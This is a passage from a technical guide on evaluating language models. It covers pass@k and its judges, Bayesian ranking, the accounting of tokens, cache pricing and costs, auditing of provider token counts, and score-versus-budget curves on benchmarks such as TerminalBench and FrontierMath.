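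*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used an 8-billion-parameter model to judge reasoning, since reading every solution by hand would take far too long. Its measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt only if the answer is right and the judge approves the chain of thought (CoT), the written working. A 32-billion-parameter base model caught up with its trained version on ordinary pass@k, but on CoT-Pass@K the trained version stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and 2025 at every k up to 1,024. The advantage was less apparent on two easier benchmarks, and Minerva showed no improvement.

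That result depends on whether the judge can recognise bad reasoning, and later work suggests that it cannot reliably. In *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) took 720 correct solutions and changed one number in the middle of each, leaving the final answer unchanged. The judge that Wen and colleagues had used accepted 92% of the altered solutions and 90% of the originals. It also accepted 71% of solutions in which only the final answer had been changed to a wrong one. Two larger judges rejected most of those wrong answers but also missed the altered steps. The audit removes much of the support for the claim that training improved reasoning at every k. It does not prove that every rejection by the judge was arbitrary, because an altered number is a milder fault than an argument that never made sense.

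Dragoi and colleagues avoid judging the reasoning and ask for reliability instead. Their measure, Cover@τ, is the share of problems that a model solves on at least a fraction τ of its attempts. If G(τ) is that share, then

pass@k = ∫₀¹ k(1 − τ)^(k−1) G(τ) dτ

A pass@k score is a weighted average, over thresholds from 0 to 100%, of the share of problems whose success rate per attempt exceeds the threshold. At k = 1 every threshold has equal weight. As k grows, thresholds near zero get more of the weight, and at k = 1,024 those below 0.07% get half of it. Uniform guessing on AIME succeeds 0.1% of the time, so much of a pass@1,024 score depends on success rates that guessing could produce.

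On five kinds of mathematics problem that differed from the training problems, the base model solved 14.9% with a threshold of 0.2 and 1.1% with a threshold of 0.8. After GRPO training, it solved 22.7% and 12.0%, respectively. A threshold discounts lucky guesses, but also a sound solution that a model finds once in a thousand attempts, which might be what someone searching for a proof needs. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends the simpler remedy of keeping k between 2 and 32.

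### A Bayesian alternative for ranking models

Pass@k is less useful for ranking models. A model that solves a question 60% of the time and one that solves it 90% of the time both have a pass@8 above 99%. Only the harder questions then separate the models, and a few chance successes on those can change the ranking. Hariri and colleagues propose estimating each model's average success rate instead, with a measure of uncertainty.

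Their method is Bayesian: it starts from an assumption about the success rate and updates it with each result. If every rate from 0 to 1 is equally plausible at the start, then after c successes in N attempts the estimate for a question is

q = (c + 1) / (N + 2)

The model's score is the average of q over the M questions, and its variance is the sum of q(1 − q) over the questions, divided by M²(N + 3). A question that the model has failed in all 80 attempts gets an estimate of 1.2%, not zero, because more attempts might succeed.

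The scores put models in exactly the same order as average accuracy does, but the method also provides a way to tell when that order is reliable. Hariri and colleagues ran 20 models 80 times on each question of four mathematics competitions, and treated neighbouring models as tied unless there was 95% confidence in their order. This left 11 to 14 distinct ranks, depending on the competition. They also simulated a 30-question test of two models with true averages of 60.8% and 62.1%. With 80 attempts per question, the models came out in the right order 84% of the time, and reaching 95% took about 200 attempts per question.

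These intervals account for random variation between attempts, but not for the choice of questions. The method also cannot replace pass@k for showing whether a model can ever find a solution, because an average success rate can hide rare successes.

### Training a model for pass@k

Developers can also train for pass@k directly. In *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models*, Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025) divided a model's attempts at each problem into groups of k. A group earned the full reward if any of its attempts was correct, and all of them shared the credit. A wrong attempt could therefore earn credit if its group included a correct one, which reduced the penalty for trying something unusual. The researchers later replaced the random grouping with a formula that averages over all possible groups, using the same counting as the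 pass@k estimator.

This objective moves effort towards hard problems. If p is the chance of solving a problem in one attempt, a small increase in p raises pass@k by k(1 − p)^(k−1) times as much. With k = 8, the multiplier is about 7.5 for a problem that the model solves 1% of the time and 0.06 for one that it solves half the time. (The training algorithm also rescales the rewards, so the actual weights differ.)

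In the experiments by Chen, Qin and colleagues, pass@k rose steadily and pass@1 did not fall. Ordinary training afterwards raised pass@1 further. These results do not contradict the proof in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, because a lower success rate on one problem need not lower the average pass@k. They do mean that two models can differ at large k because their developers trained them for different objectives. A report that compares such models should state each model's training objective and the k used in training, if the developers have published them.

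### Which claims a large-k result supports

A pass@k score describes what a model can reach under particular limits, including the length of each attempt. Taşaltı and colleagues found that small Qwen3.5 models had a pass@64 of 40.0% on AIME 2026 when most attempts ran out of tokens. When the researchers raised the limit to about 64,000 tokens, pass@64 rose to 96.7%.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
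| The model can solve this problem | One success, if the answer is hard to guess or someone has checked the reasoning |
| The model cannot solve this problem | No number of failures is enough; n failures only limit its success rate to about 3/n under the tested settings |
| Training extended what the model can solve | Pass@k before and after training under the same token and tool limits, with the problems gained and lost and a check for guessing |
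| The model is better for someone who takes its first answer | Pass@1 |
| The model is better for someone who can check answers and retry | Pass@k at a matched budget, with k no larger than that person can afford |

Giving both systems the same number of attempts, k, does not hold them to the same compute budget, because the length of their answers can differ. When Cheng and colleagues trained models on one area at a time, answers grew longer in mathematics and science and shorter in programming, logic and work with tables. Sixty-four attempts can therefore use more or less compute after training than before, even with the same underlying model.

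## Counting what was spent

Two systems that make the same number of attempts can use very different amounts of compute, so a report has to measure compute use in a unit other than attempts. The usual choices are tokens, dollars, arithmetic operations, elapsed time and model calls.

| Unit | What it measures | What distorts it | Who needs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Text read and written | Different tokenizers, different model sizes, mixing input with output | Researchers comparing methods on one model |
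| Dollars | What the customer pays | Price changes, discounts, choice of provider | Buyers |
| Arithmetic operations | Work done by the hardware | Unpublished model sizes, long contexts | Researchers comparing models of different sizes |
| Elapsed time | How long the user waits | Server load, rate limits, attempts running side by side | Users with a deadline |
| Calls | Requests sent to the model | Calls of very different lengths | Developers looking for waste in an agent |

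### What distorts each unit

A tokenizer splits text into tokens, and different model families use different tokenizers. *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (2026) found that the token count for a given text depends on the tokenizer, and that the difference between tokenizers varies with the kind of text. This difference can be very large outside English. *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (2026) found that the Marathi versions of a set of sentences took 5.0 times as many tokens as the English versions with GPT-4's tokenizer, but 2.1 times as many with Mistral-Nemo's.

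A token also takes more work in a large model than in a small one. The usual estimate is 2 × N arithmetic operations per token, where N is the number of active parameters, because the hardware does about one multiplication and one addition for each one. Active parameters are those the model uses for a given token, which in many large models are only some of the total. A model with 40 billion active parameters that processes a million tokens therefore does about 8 × 10^16 operations. The estimate leaves out the work of relating each token to the earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text. The token count should exclude tokens whose processed form the provider has stored and can reuse.

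For most commercial models, outsiders have to guess N, the number of active parameters. Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026) estimate that testing 47 model configurations on *GIM*, a benchmark of 820 reasoning problems, took a total of roughly 10^21 operations. Each configuration used about 56 million tokens, so the total implies an average of about 190 billion active parameters. The tokens were measured, but the accuracy of the operations estimate depends on this assumed parameter count.

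Elapsed time is a poor measure of compute when attempts run in parallel, because 256 simultaneous samples take only as long as the slowest one. It also depends on the test setup. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran agents on hundreds of virtual machines at once, and they warn that rate-limit errors could make their recorded times unrepresentative of ordinary use.

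Calls are easy to count but differ greatly in cost. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (Park, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that runs a simple text search when its context, the text it has accumulated so far, is 100,000 tokens long. That call can cost as much as 1,000 tokens of output even if the search returns almost nothing. A tester can't work out the cost from context length alone either, because among sessions with contexts of similar length, those with more tool calls cost between 1.6 and 26 times as much.

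Making fewer calls may save less than expected. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared marking each criterion of a rubric in a separate call with marking the whole rubric in one call. For DeepSeek, the single call cut input tokens by about two thirds but output tokens by only about a third, and output made up most of the cost.

### Research and purchasing need different units

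In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor and colleagues distinguish between evaluating a model for research and choosing one to buy. Dollars are a poor measure for research. A result in dollars goes out of date when a provider changes its prices, as when OpenAI cut the price of o3 by 80% without changing the model. A large provider may also charge less for the same work because of economies of scale.

Buyers care about price, and proxies for it can mislead them. Mistral promoted its Mixtral models with a chart that used active parameters as a proxy for cost. On that chart, Mixtral 8x7B looked about as expensive as Llama 2 13B, but in June 2024 the provider Anyscale charged twice as much for Mixtral. Kapoor and colleagues add that if every developer chose the proxy that made its own model look best, cost comparisons would become useless.

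Measuring spending in tokens or in dollars can change which models look efficient. On the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, Claude Opus 4.1 offered one of the best trade-offs between accuracy and spending on three of eight benchmarks when spending was measured in tokens, but on only one when it was measured in dollars. The model cost $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens, while GPT-5 cost $1.25 and $10.

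A report can serve both kinds of reader by giving the token counts for each type of token, along with the prices and their date. A buyer can then apply current prices to an older run. Readers cannot work out the token counts from a dollar total alone.

### What belongs in the count

The count should cover all the work that went into the score:

- samples that the system discarded
- attempts that failed or had to restart
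- reasoning tokens
- context that the model read again
- calls that summarised earlier work
- calls to verifiers and judges
- tools, such as paid search and the computers that run the code
- the one-time cost of tuning the system

Leaving out failures understates how much compute a system uses. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models four times on each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The models generally used more tokens on the 100 tasks that all of them failed than on the 230 that all of them solved. The difference was under half a million tokens per task for GPT-5 and about two million for Kimi-K2. Bai and colleagues suggest that the models lack a reliable way to recognise when they can't solve a task and stop.

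A convenient sample of tasks can cause the same error. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (Srinivasan and Menzies, 2026) examined runs on a smaller version of the same benchmark and found that an attempt cost $4.38 on the hardest tasks and $2.59 on medium ones. Testers sometimes prefer medium tasks because they separate good agents from bad ones, but estimating the cost of the full benchmark from those tasks alone gave a figure about 20% too low.

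Even on a single task, one run is weak evidence of the usual cost. Bai and colleagues found that the most expensive of four runs typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases used 30 times as many tokens. A report should therefore give the spread of costs across runs as well as the average.

Some discarded work is never logged. *Think Before You Act* (2026) describes a system that checks the actions an agent proposes and can send them back for revision. The paper's token counts for one benchmark omit the proposals sent back, though it reports that there were 0.39 per run with GPT-4.1 and 0.08 with Claude Opus 4.6. Software can also retry failed requests without recording them. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* counts the requests its own program issued, but not the retries made by the library that sent them.

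Re-read context is the largest item for many agents, and a count of output tokens leaves it out. A language model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so the scaffold has to send the instructions, the tool descriptions and the whole history again each time. Park and colleagues measured the instructions and tool descriptions in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, at about 12,800 tokens. Over 80 calls, they add up to about a million tokens of input. Providers charge less for text they have recently processed, but re-reading it still made up as much as 73% of the cost in the longest sessions Park and colleagues studied.

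Some scaffolds keep the context short by having a model summarise it. The provider charges for both the old context the model reads and the summary it writes. Replacing the old text also invalidates the provider's cached copy from the point of the change onwards, so the provider charges more for the new text on the next call.

Reports should count verifiers separately from judges. A verifier that chooses which answer to submit is part of the system, and a buyer who wants the same score has to pay for it. A judge that marks the finished answer is an expense of running the test, as is a model that plays a customer. In *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification* (2026), the shopping agents used an average of 417,000 tokens per trial, while the simulated customer and the judge used another 347,000. Adding the two figures would nearly double the agent's apparent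 token use, and leaving out the second would mislead anyone planning to repeat the test.

Tuning is a fixed cost, so it matters less the more someone uses the system. Kapoor and colleagues searched for prompts and examples that would let a model answer questions from HotPotQA, which require combining several documents, with fewer tokens but similar accuracy. Their version cost 53% less per question than the standard version with GPT-3.5 and 41% less with Llama-3-70B. The savings covered the cost of the search after 1,350 questions. The test had only 200, so the tuning cost more than it saved there. A report should give the fixed cost and the cost per task separately, so that readers can divide the fixed cost by their own number of tasks.

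Kapoor and colleagues say in the leaderboard paper that many evaluations do not report cost. Nobody appears to have surveyed what is missing from the evaluations that do, but the most likely omissions are rejected drafts, automatic retries, tools and tuning, because none of these has to appear in the token log of the final run. Srinivasan and Menzies, for example, exclude hosting, external tools and human review from their estimates. The provider's totals normally include reasoning tokens and re-read context, so a report misses these only when it counts just the visible answer.

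### From tokens to dollars

Providers price four kinds of token differently. If a call begins with text that the provider has recently processed, the provider can reuse the stored result, and charges much less for those tokens. This is a cache read. Storing new text for later calls is a cache write, which usually costs slightly more than ordinary input. Srinivasan and Menzies calculate the cost of a call as

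C = (I − R − W)p_I + R p_R + W p_W + O p_O

where

- C is the cost of the call
- I is the total number of input tokens, including cached ones
- R is the number of input tokens read from the cache
- W is the number of input tokens written to the cache
- O is the number of output tokens, including any reasoning tokens billed as output
- p_I, p_R, p_W and p_O are the prices per token of ordinary input, cache reads, cache writes and output.

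The part in brackets, I − R − W, is the input that was neither read from the cache nor written to it. Adding up the costs of all the calls gives the cost of the run.

Suppose a run has 1,000,000 input tokens and 20,000 output tokens. Of the input tokens, it reads 900,000 from the cache and writes 50,000 to it. The prices here are invented.

| Type of token | Number | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
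| Ordinary input | 50,000 | $3.00 | $0.15 |
| Cache reads | 900,000 | $0.30 | $0.27 |
| Cache writes | 50,000 | $3.75 | $0.19 |
| Output | 20,000 | $15.00 | $0.30 |
| Total | | | $0.91 |

A tester who ignored caching and charged all the input at the ordinary price would get $3.30. Adding the cache charges to that total would count the cached tokens twice and give $3.76.

Testers can also make the opposite mistake, because some providers include cached tokens in the input total and others list them separately. If the log gives the input as 50,000 tokens with cached tokens already excluded, and the tester subtracts them again, the cost comes out at an obviously wrong −$1.94.

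Caching matters even more at late-2026 prices. Park and colleagues list Claude Opus 5.5 at $4.40 per million tokens for ordinary input and $0.22 for cache reads, a twentieth as much. At these prices, the same run would cost $1.13, but a tester who ignored caching would calculate $4.84. For the GPT-6 models they tested, input and cache prices double and output prices rise by 50% when a call has more than 272,000 input tokens. A tester then needs token counts for each call, since totals for the run do not show which calls crossed the limit.

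Errors of this kind have appeared on a public leaderboard. Srinivasan and Menzies recalculated costs from the token logs of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. For one run on 50 programming tasks, the published cost was $489.29, 11.7 times the recalculated cost of $41.76. Another run had a published cost of $1,789.67 and a recalculated cost of $180.13. Both runs used Anthropic models, and their logs were consistent with cached tokens having been counted twice. An identical agent that ran about five hours before one of them had a very different published cost but a similar recalculated cost, which also suggests an accounting error.

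Such large errors were rare. Across 333 runs, the median ratio of published to recalculated cost was 1.00. Some of the other differences were not errors. The published costs of 16 runs with o3 were five times what they would be under the newer price list, because they used the model's original prices. The recalculated figures use standardised prices and assume a cache price where the logs lack one, so they do not show what anyone actually paid.

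### Token counts that outsiders cannot check

Testers who use a commercial model usually copy the token counts from the usage record that comes with each answer. If the tokenizer is public, they can recount the visible text, but *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* left out Claude and Gemini because their tokenizers are not public. Testers cannot recount reasoning that the provider hides. According to Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026) in *Token Inflation*, Google's Gemini 2.5 models, like OpenAI's o1 and o3, return only a summary of their reasoning.

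The number of tokens a model generated cannot always be determined from its text, even when the text is complete and visible, because a model may produce the same word as one token or as two shorter ones. *Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service* (2025) points out that two customers can therefore send the same prompt to the same model, receive identical answers and pay different amounts.

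*Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) called for audits of token inflation, in which a provider reports too many tokens or pads the reasoning, and call inflation, in which it overcharges for the hidden model calls inside an agent service. Researchers have since proposed several auditing methods. In *CoIn* (2025), the provider turns the hidden tokens into numerical fingerprints and combines them in a hash tree, which lets an auditor check the count. The auditor also tests whether the reasoning is relevant to the answer. The method detected up to 94.7% of inflated counts. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) instead uses the question and answer to estimate how long the reasoning should have been, and flags bills that differ too much from the estimate.

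Hoque and colleagues tested both methods and a third, statistical one, and found that a dishonest provider could get past all three. All three rely on evidence that the provider supplies or controls. Reasoning can be relevant to an answer even if the model didn't write it during that call, and a plausible length may not be the actual one. The researchers simulated the dishonest provider, so the results are not evidence that any company inflates its counts, but they do mean that an audit based on the provider's own evidence cannot guarantee the count.

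Newer work tries to tie the count to evidence that is harder to fake. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes TokenProv, a system for services in which a broker passes a customer's calls to one or more providers. The customer signs a spending policy, and the broker and provider both sign a record of each call the provider accepts. An auditor then matches every accepted call to exactly one receipt, which exposes duplicate charges and missing calls.

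TokenProv verifies the usage on a receipt through either protected hardware that certifies what it ran or a cryptographic proof. The receipt lists newly processed input, cache reads, cache writes, reasoning and output separately. In tests of signed receipts with five models, throughput was between 94% and 107% of normal, so the record-keeping need not slow a service much. Generating proofs takes longer, but the provider can wait until someone asks for an audit.

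TokenProv works only if providers take part, and it can match only calls for which someone kept a signed record. Without such a system, a tester can keep the raw usage records and label the counts as provider-reported. If the model is openly available, the tester can run it and count the tokens directly.

### Equivalent tokens

Some researchers combine input and output into one number. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Escher-Loop*, compared methods for improving programs automatically, and gave each method 10 million "equivalent tokens" per task. They defined these as

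T_eq = T_out + 0.25 T_in

where T_out is the number of output tokens and T_in the number of input tokens. The weight of 0.25 comes from the service they used, which charged a quarter as much for input as for output. This is better than simply adding input and output, and easier to enforce during a run than a full bill.

But the weight depends on one provider's prices. Input costs a fifth as much as output in the invented example above and for Claude Opus 5.5. The weight also does not measure computation, because an input token and an output token take about the same number of operations by the 2 × N estimate.

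The formula's larger weakness is that it has no term for caching. The run in the example comes to 270,000 equivalent tokens. Input accounts for 250,000 of these, although most of it was read from the cache at a lower price. A second system that read 100,000 tokens of uncached input and wrote 245,000 tokens of output would also come to 270,000 equivalent tokens, but at the same prices it would cost $3.98, compared with $0.91 for the first run.

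## Testing a model at several budgets

The choice of budget can decide which method looks better. *Interaction Scaling* (2026) compares ways of using Claude Sonnet 4 on 15 hard programming tasks. With 1,000 tokens per task, best-of-n passed 80.0% of the tasks, while a single agent that kept revising its program after feedback passed 57.8%. With 5,000 tokens, best-of-n passed 77.8% and the revising agent 93.3%. A tester who stopped at 1,000 tokens would have recommended the wrong method to anyone able to afford 5,000. (The small drop for best-of-n is within the noise. Each figure averages three runs, so the drop comes to one result in 45.)

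A score-versus-compute curve, which plots the score against the compute a system may use, makes such a crossing visible.

### Building the curve

The tester first sets a cap, the largest budget any attempt may use. The time a person would need for the task gives a starting point, since longer tasks generally need more tokens. For software and cybersecurity tasks, AISI estimates thousands of tokens for a task that would take a person a minute, millions for an hour and billions for a week. These estimates are only orders of magnitude, and they rise faster with task length than the roughly proportional relation AISI fitted to its data.

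The tester then runs several attempts at each task up to the cap, and logs the running token total whenever the agent submits an answer. That log is enough to work out the score at any smaller budget. McFadyen and colleagues define the curve for attempt i as

S_i(t) = s_i if κ_i ≤ t, and 0 otherwise

where

- t is a budget in tokens
- s_i is the best score the attempt ever reached (1 for a correct answer, on benchmarks that mark answers simply right or wrong)
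- κ_i is the number of tokens the attempt had used when it first reached that score.

The benchmark's curve is the average of S_i(t) over all attempts and tasks.

Suppose an agent makes five attempts at a task with a cap of 10 million tokens. Three succeed, after 400,000, 1.5 million and 6 million tokens. The curve of success rate against token budget for that task is at 20% for 1 million tokens, 40% for 2 million and 60% for 10 million.

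This requires grading every submission, not just the last. METR (2026) warns that intermediate scores are hard to get when checking answers is expensive.

### One long attempt or separate runs

Where a model gives only one answer, a tester can cut its reasoning short instead. Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Complexity*, had five openly available models reason for up to 16,000 tokens about problems such as sorting a list. They cut off the reasoning at a series of budgets from 1,000 tokens upwards and made the model answer from what it had written so far. Every point on the curve comes from the same reasoning, so chance differences between runs do not affect the comparison. The method needs the full reasoning text, which most commercial providers withhold.

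A curve made this way can fall as the budget grows, because a model may have the right answer at 4,000 tokens and a wrong one by 8,000. McFadyen and colleagues count each attempt's best score so far, so their curves never fall.

The alternative is to run fresh attempts at each budget. METR points out that the two approaches are comparable only if the agent's behaviour doesn't depend on what it expects to happen later. Someone given a week for a job starts differently from someone given a day, so inspecting the week-long job after one day would underrate what a person can do in a day. Similarly, if an agent knows it has 10 million tokens, its progress after 1 million may be a poor guide to what it would do with a budget of 1 million.

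McFadyen and colleagues took their curves from long attempts and do not say whether the models were told their caps. If they were, the scores shown for small budgets may be too low.

### Telling the model its budget

METR recommends telling agents both their budget and the scoring rule, though it says the size of the effect is unclear. An agent told its budget can adjust how widely it searches and when it submits. Otherwise, it may stop with most of the budget unused or run out before submitting anything.

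The announcement has to define which tokens count toward the budget. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) includes a prompt telling the agent that only its own output counts, not the task description or the environment's replies. After each step, the agent learns how many tokens it has just used and how many it has left. It must also state in advance how many the next step will take.

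Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, found that information about the remaining budget helped agents that search the web. They limited the number of times Gemini 2.5 Pro could use each tool and tested it on BrowseComp, a set of hard search questions. Raising the limit from 30 to 100 only increased the average number of searches per question from 13.8 to 14.2. The agent usually stopped because it concluded that it had found an answer or was stuck.

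Liu and colleagues then added a tracker that showed the agent how much of its budget remained. With the tracker and a limit of 10, the agent scored 12.8% at 6.8 cents per question, compared with 12.6% at 9.9 cents without the tracker and with a limit of 100. When the limit was 100 for both, the tracker raised accuracy by 1.0 to 2.6 points in all nine combinations of three models and three benchmarks. But the tracker also gave advice on how to use the tools at different budget levels, so the gain may not come only from showing the remaining budget.

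A stricter experiment, reported in *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (Nabi, Ul Alam and colleagues, 2026), found no benefit from telling a model its budget. It ran Qwen3-Coder-30B, an openly available programming model, four times per condition on each of 136 small repair tasks. The model fixed the program in 73.5% of runs without a cap, 53.5% with a 1,532-token cap that the prompt did not mention, and 57.9% when the prompt stated the cap.

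The apparent 4.4-point gain from the announcement may not be due to what it said. Nabi and colleagues also tested a placebo, a sentence of similar length saying that the task was one of a batch of automated evaluations. With the same cap, the model scored 60.7% with the placebo and 2.8 points lower with the announcement (95% confidence interval for the difference, −6.2 to +0.7). Stating a limit without enforcing it also had little effect. When told that it had 1,532 tokens, the model still ran to a hidden ceiling of 40,000 in 121 of 544 runs, compared with 136 when the prompt mentioned no limit.

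Both results can be right, because the search agents gave up early with budget to spare, while the repair agent had budget for about two tries and so had little to plan. Both experiments used models well behind those of late 2026, though more capable models may not budget better. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked five leading agents to predict how much more budget they would need to finish a task, and found a weak correlation, about 0.35, between how strong an agent was and how well it judged its budget.

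A tester should tell the model its budget if the intended users would. The tester should also publish the exact wording, because even an irrelevant sentence in the prompt changed the score by 7 points in an experiment by Nabi and colleagues.

### Seven benchmarks at large budgets

In June 2026, McFadyen and colleagues published curves for 12 models on seven benchmarks. Their main experiment used six of the models, released between May 2025 and March 2026: Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4. All six took five benchmarks:

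- TerminalBench, tasks on a computer's command line
- SWE-Bench Pro, repairs and additions to real software
- FrontierMath, advanced mathematics problems
- Humanity's Last Exam, expert questions from many fields
- HealthBench Hard, medical conversations that a model marks against criteria written by doctors.

The other two benchmarks cover cybersecurity, and the researchers reused earlier results for both. The first tested ten models on 71 short hacking tasks, with a cap of 50 million tokens. The second, The Last Ones, tested five models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, with a cap of 100 million tokens.

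Each model made five attempts at each task, except in the main experiment, where it made five under each of two feedback conditions. With oracle feedback, the scaffold reported whether each submission was correct and stopped at the first correct one. Without feedback, it reported only that the answer had been saved, and prompted the model to refine it or try another approach. The hacking tasks and The Last Ones had only oracle feedback.

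A model could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. When its context passed 130,000 tokens, the scaffold replaced the older part with a summary. The scaffold ended the attempt if a separate model judged three or more submissions in a row equivalent. The token counts include both input and output, so re-reading the context can use much of a 10-million-token budget.

The researchers also looked up the budgets that other testers normally use, but 42 of the 61 sources they examined gave no token limit. For TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro, they used their own runs to convert published limits on time or number of turns into tokens. The table gives the average gain from the typical budget to the cap, and the last column gives that gain per tenfold increase in budget.

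| Benchmark | Tasks | Typical budget (tokens) | Cap (tokens) | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench Hard | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

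McFadyen and colleagues conclude that raising budgets beyond typical levels would improve scores little on the two software benchmarks, but the last column suggests otherwise for TerminalBench. Its score rose only slightly because the budget grew by just 37%, and it was rising faster per tenfold increase in budget than the score on Humanity's Last Exam. The curve is most clearly flat for HealthBench, where the score barely rose with over 600 times the budget.

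The two large gains also call for caution. FrontierMath had only 12 tasks, and its gain varied widely (reported as 11.7 ± 11.0). On Humanity's Last Exam, the models had no tools and could use at most 16,000 reasoning tokens per call, so a larger budget mainly allowed more submissions rather than longer reasoning. The gain was 15.5 points with oracle feedback and 8.3 without. The typical budget of 64,000 tokens also counts only output, while the curve counts both input and output, which probably overstates the gain slightly.

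AISI reports in a blog post on the same research that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. This is consistent with the small gains in the table, which start from higher budgets. On SWE-Bench Pro, the paper's range begins at 16 million tokens, above the blog post's maximum of 10 million. Typical budgets for TerminalBench ran from about 0.9 million to 7.3 million tokens, and the paper reports the gain from the top of that range.

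The blog post does not make clear whether the 25% gain from 1 million to 10 million tokens is relative or in percentage points. The models averaged about 66% on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens, so their average at 1 million would be about 53% if the gain is relative and about 41% if it is in points. A report should give both scores and both budgets.

### Finding the plateau

To check whether a curve has levelled off, McFadyen and colleagues calculate its slope over the last doubling of the budget:

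slope at the cap = [y(cap) − y(cap/2)] / log₁₀(2)

Here y is the score in percentage points. Dividing by log₁₀(2), about 0.301, converts the gain from a doubling into the gain from a tenfold increase at the same rate. If a model scores 60% with 5 million tokens and 62% with 10 million, the slope is 2/0.301, or about 6.6 points per tenfold increase. McFadyen and colleagues treat a slope below 1 point as a plateau.

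By this rule, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens, and all ten were still improving on the short hacking tasks at 50 million. On HealthBench, all six had levelled off within the typical budget of 16,000 tokens. On The Last Ones, Claude Sonnet 4.5 levelled off at a low score, while Mythos Preview levelled off after completing most of the steps.

The threshold is very sensitive to chance. A slope of 1 point per tenfold increase is a gain of 0.3 points over the last doubling. With five attempts at each of 100 tasks, one late success adds 0.2 points, so two late successes out of 500 attempts are enough to reclassify a plateau as a rising curve. With the 12 tasks of FrontierMath, a single late success gives a slope of 5.5. Such noise may explain an odd result on SWE-Bench Pro, where Claude Opus 4.5 was still improving only when it had no feedback, while Opus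 4.6 was still improving only when it did. A tester should calculate a confidence interval for the slope by resampling the tasks before calling a curve flat.

A stopping rule can also flatten the curve of score against budget. Without feedback, 92% of the attempts on SWE-Bench Pro ended because the model kept submitting equivalent answers, and 8% used up their 30 million tokens. A larger cap would have made no difference to most of these attempts, although a scaffold that pushed the model towards new ideas might have. On TerminalBench, 34% of the attempts without feedback ran out of tokens. Reporting why attempts ended lets readers judge whether a larger cap could have changed the results.

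A flat stretch does not always last either. AISI found that no model completed The Last Ones with a budget under 30 million tokens. If the benchmark had counted only complete attacks, a test that stopped at 10 million tokens would have shown scores of zero at every budget. Counting completed steps shows progress at lower budgets.

METR describes a common shortcut of giving models enough tokens for their scores to plateau, then reporting those scores. This works only if the scores level off at a cost the tester can afford.

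### Resubmission, feedback and parallel attempts

Letting models submit more than one answer raised scores on all five main benchmarks. The table shows the gain from the first submission to the best one, averaged over both feedback conditions, and the number of submissions it took to get 90% of that gain.

| Benchmark | Gain in points | Submissions for 90% of the gain, no feedback | With oracle feedback |
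|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 17.3 | 12 | 13 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 14.4 | 4 | 3 |
| HealthBench Hard | 14.2 | 3 | 3 |
| TerminalBench | 10.4 | 14 | 5 |
| FrontierMath | 6.4 | 3 | 3 |

Oracle feedback made the most difference on Humanity's Last Exam, where resubmission added 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without it. A model told that its answer is wrong can rule it out and try another. McFadyen and colleagues removed the multiple-choice questions, which a model could have solved by elimination. On SWE-Bench Pro, resubmission added 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without it. On the other three benchmarks, the effect of feedback on eventual success was not statistically significant.

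The researchers suggest using oracle feedback where real users would have a similar check, such as running the code or verifying a proof. Someone asking an expert-level question usually has no check like that, so the 9.3 points are closer to what that person could hope for.

Even that figure is too generous, because the curves plot the score of the best submission so far in both conditions. This kind of "no feedback" score is therefore a form of pass@k within a single attempt, and a user without the answer key could not tell which submission was right.

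When McFadyen and colleagues scored the first or last submission instead, solve rates fell on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse. Solve rates did not fall on SWE-Bench Pro, where models that found a correct answer kept it. The paper gives no figures for these changes but reports that its findings on serial and parallel scaling stayed the same. In a small pilot, using a language model to choose among the submissions recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks.

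Taking the best score causes a further problem on HealthBench, where the marking is noisy. On a scale from 0 to 1, the marks from GPT-4o-mini, the judge, differed from the consensus of two stronger models with a standard deviation of 0.24. The researchers argue that these errors cancel out because they go equally in both directions. They would cancel in an average, but the highest of several marks tends to be one that was too high. If the errors were independent, the best of three equally good answers would score about 0.20 too high on average. The real inflation is probably smaller, since a judge may repeat the same error on similar answers, but it could account for part of the 14-point gain. This is less of a concern on Humanity's Last Exam, where the same judge accepted only one of 2,186 wrong answers.

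A tester can avoid these problems by plotting a second curve that scores, at each budget, the latest answer each attempt has submitted by that point. This is the relevant curve for a user without an answer key.

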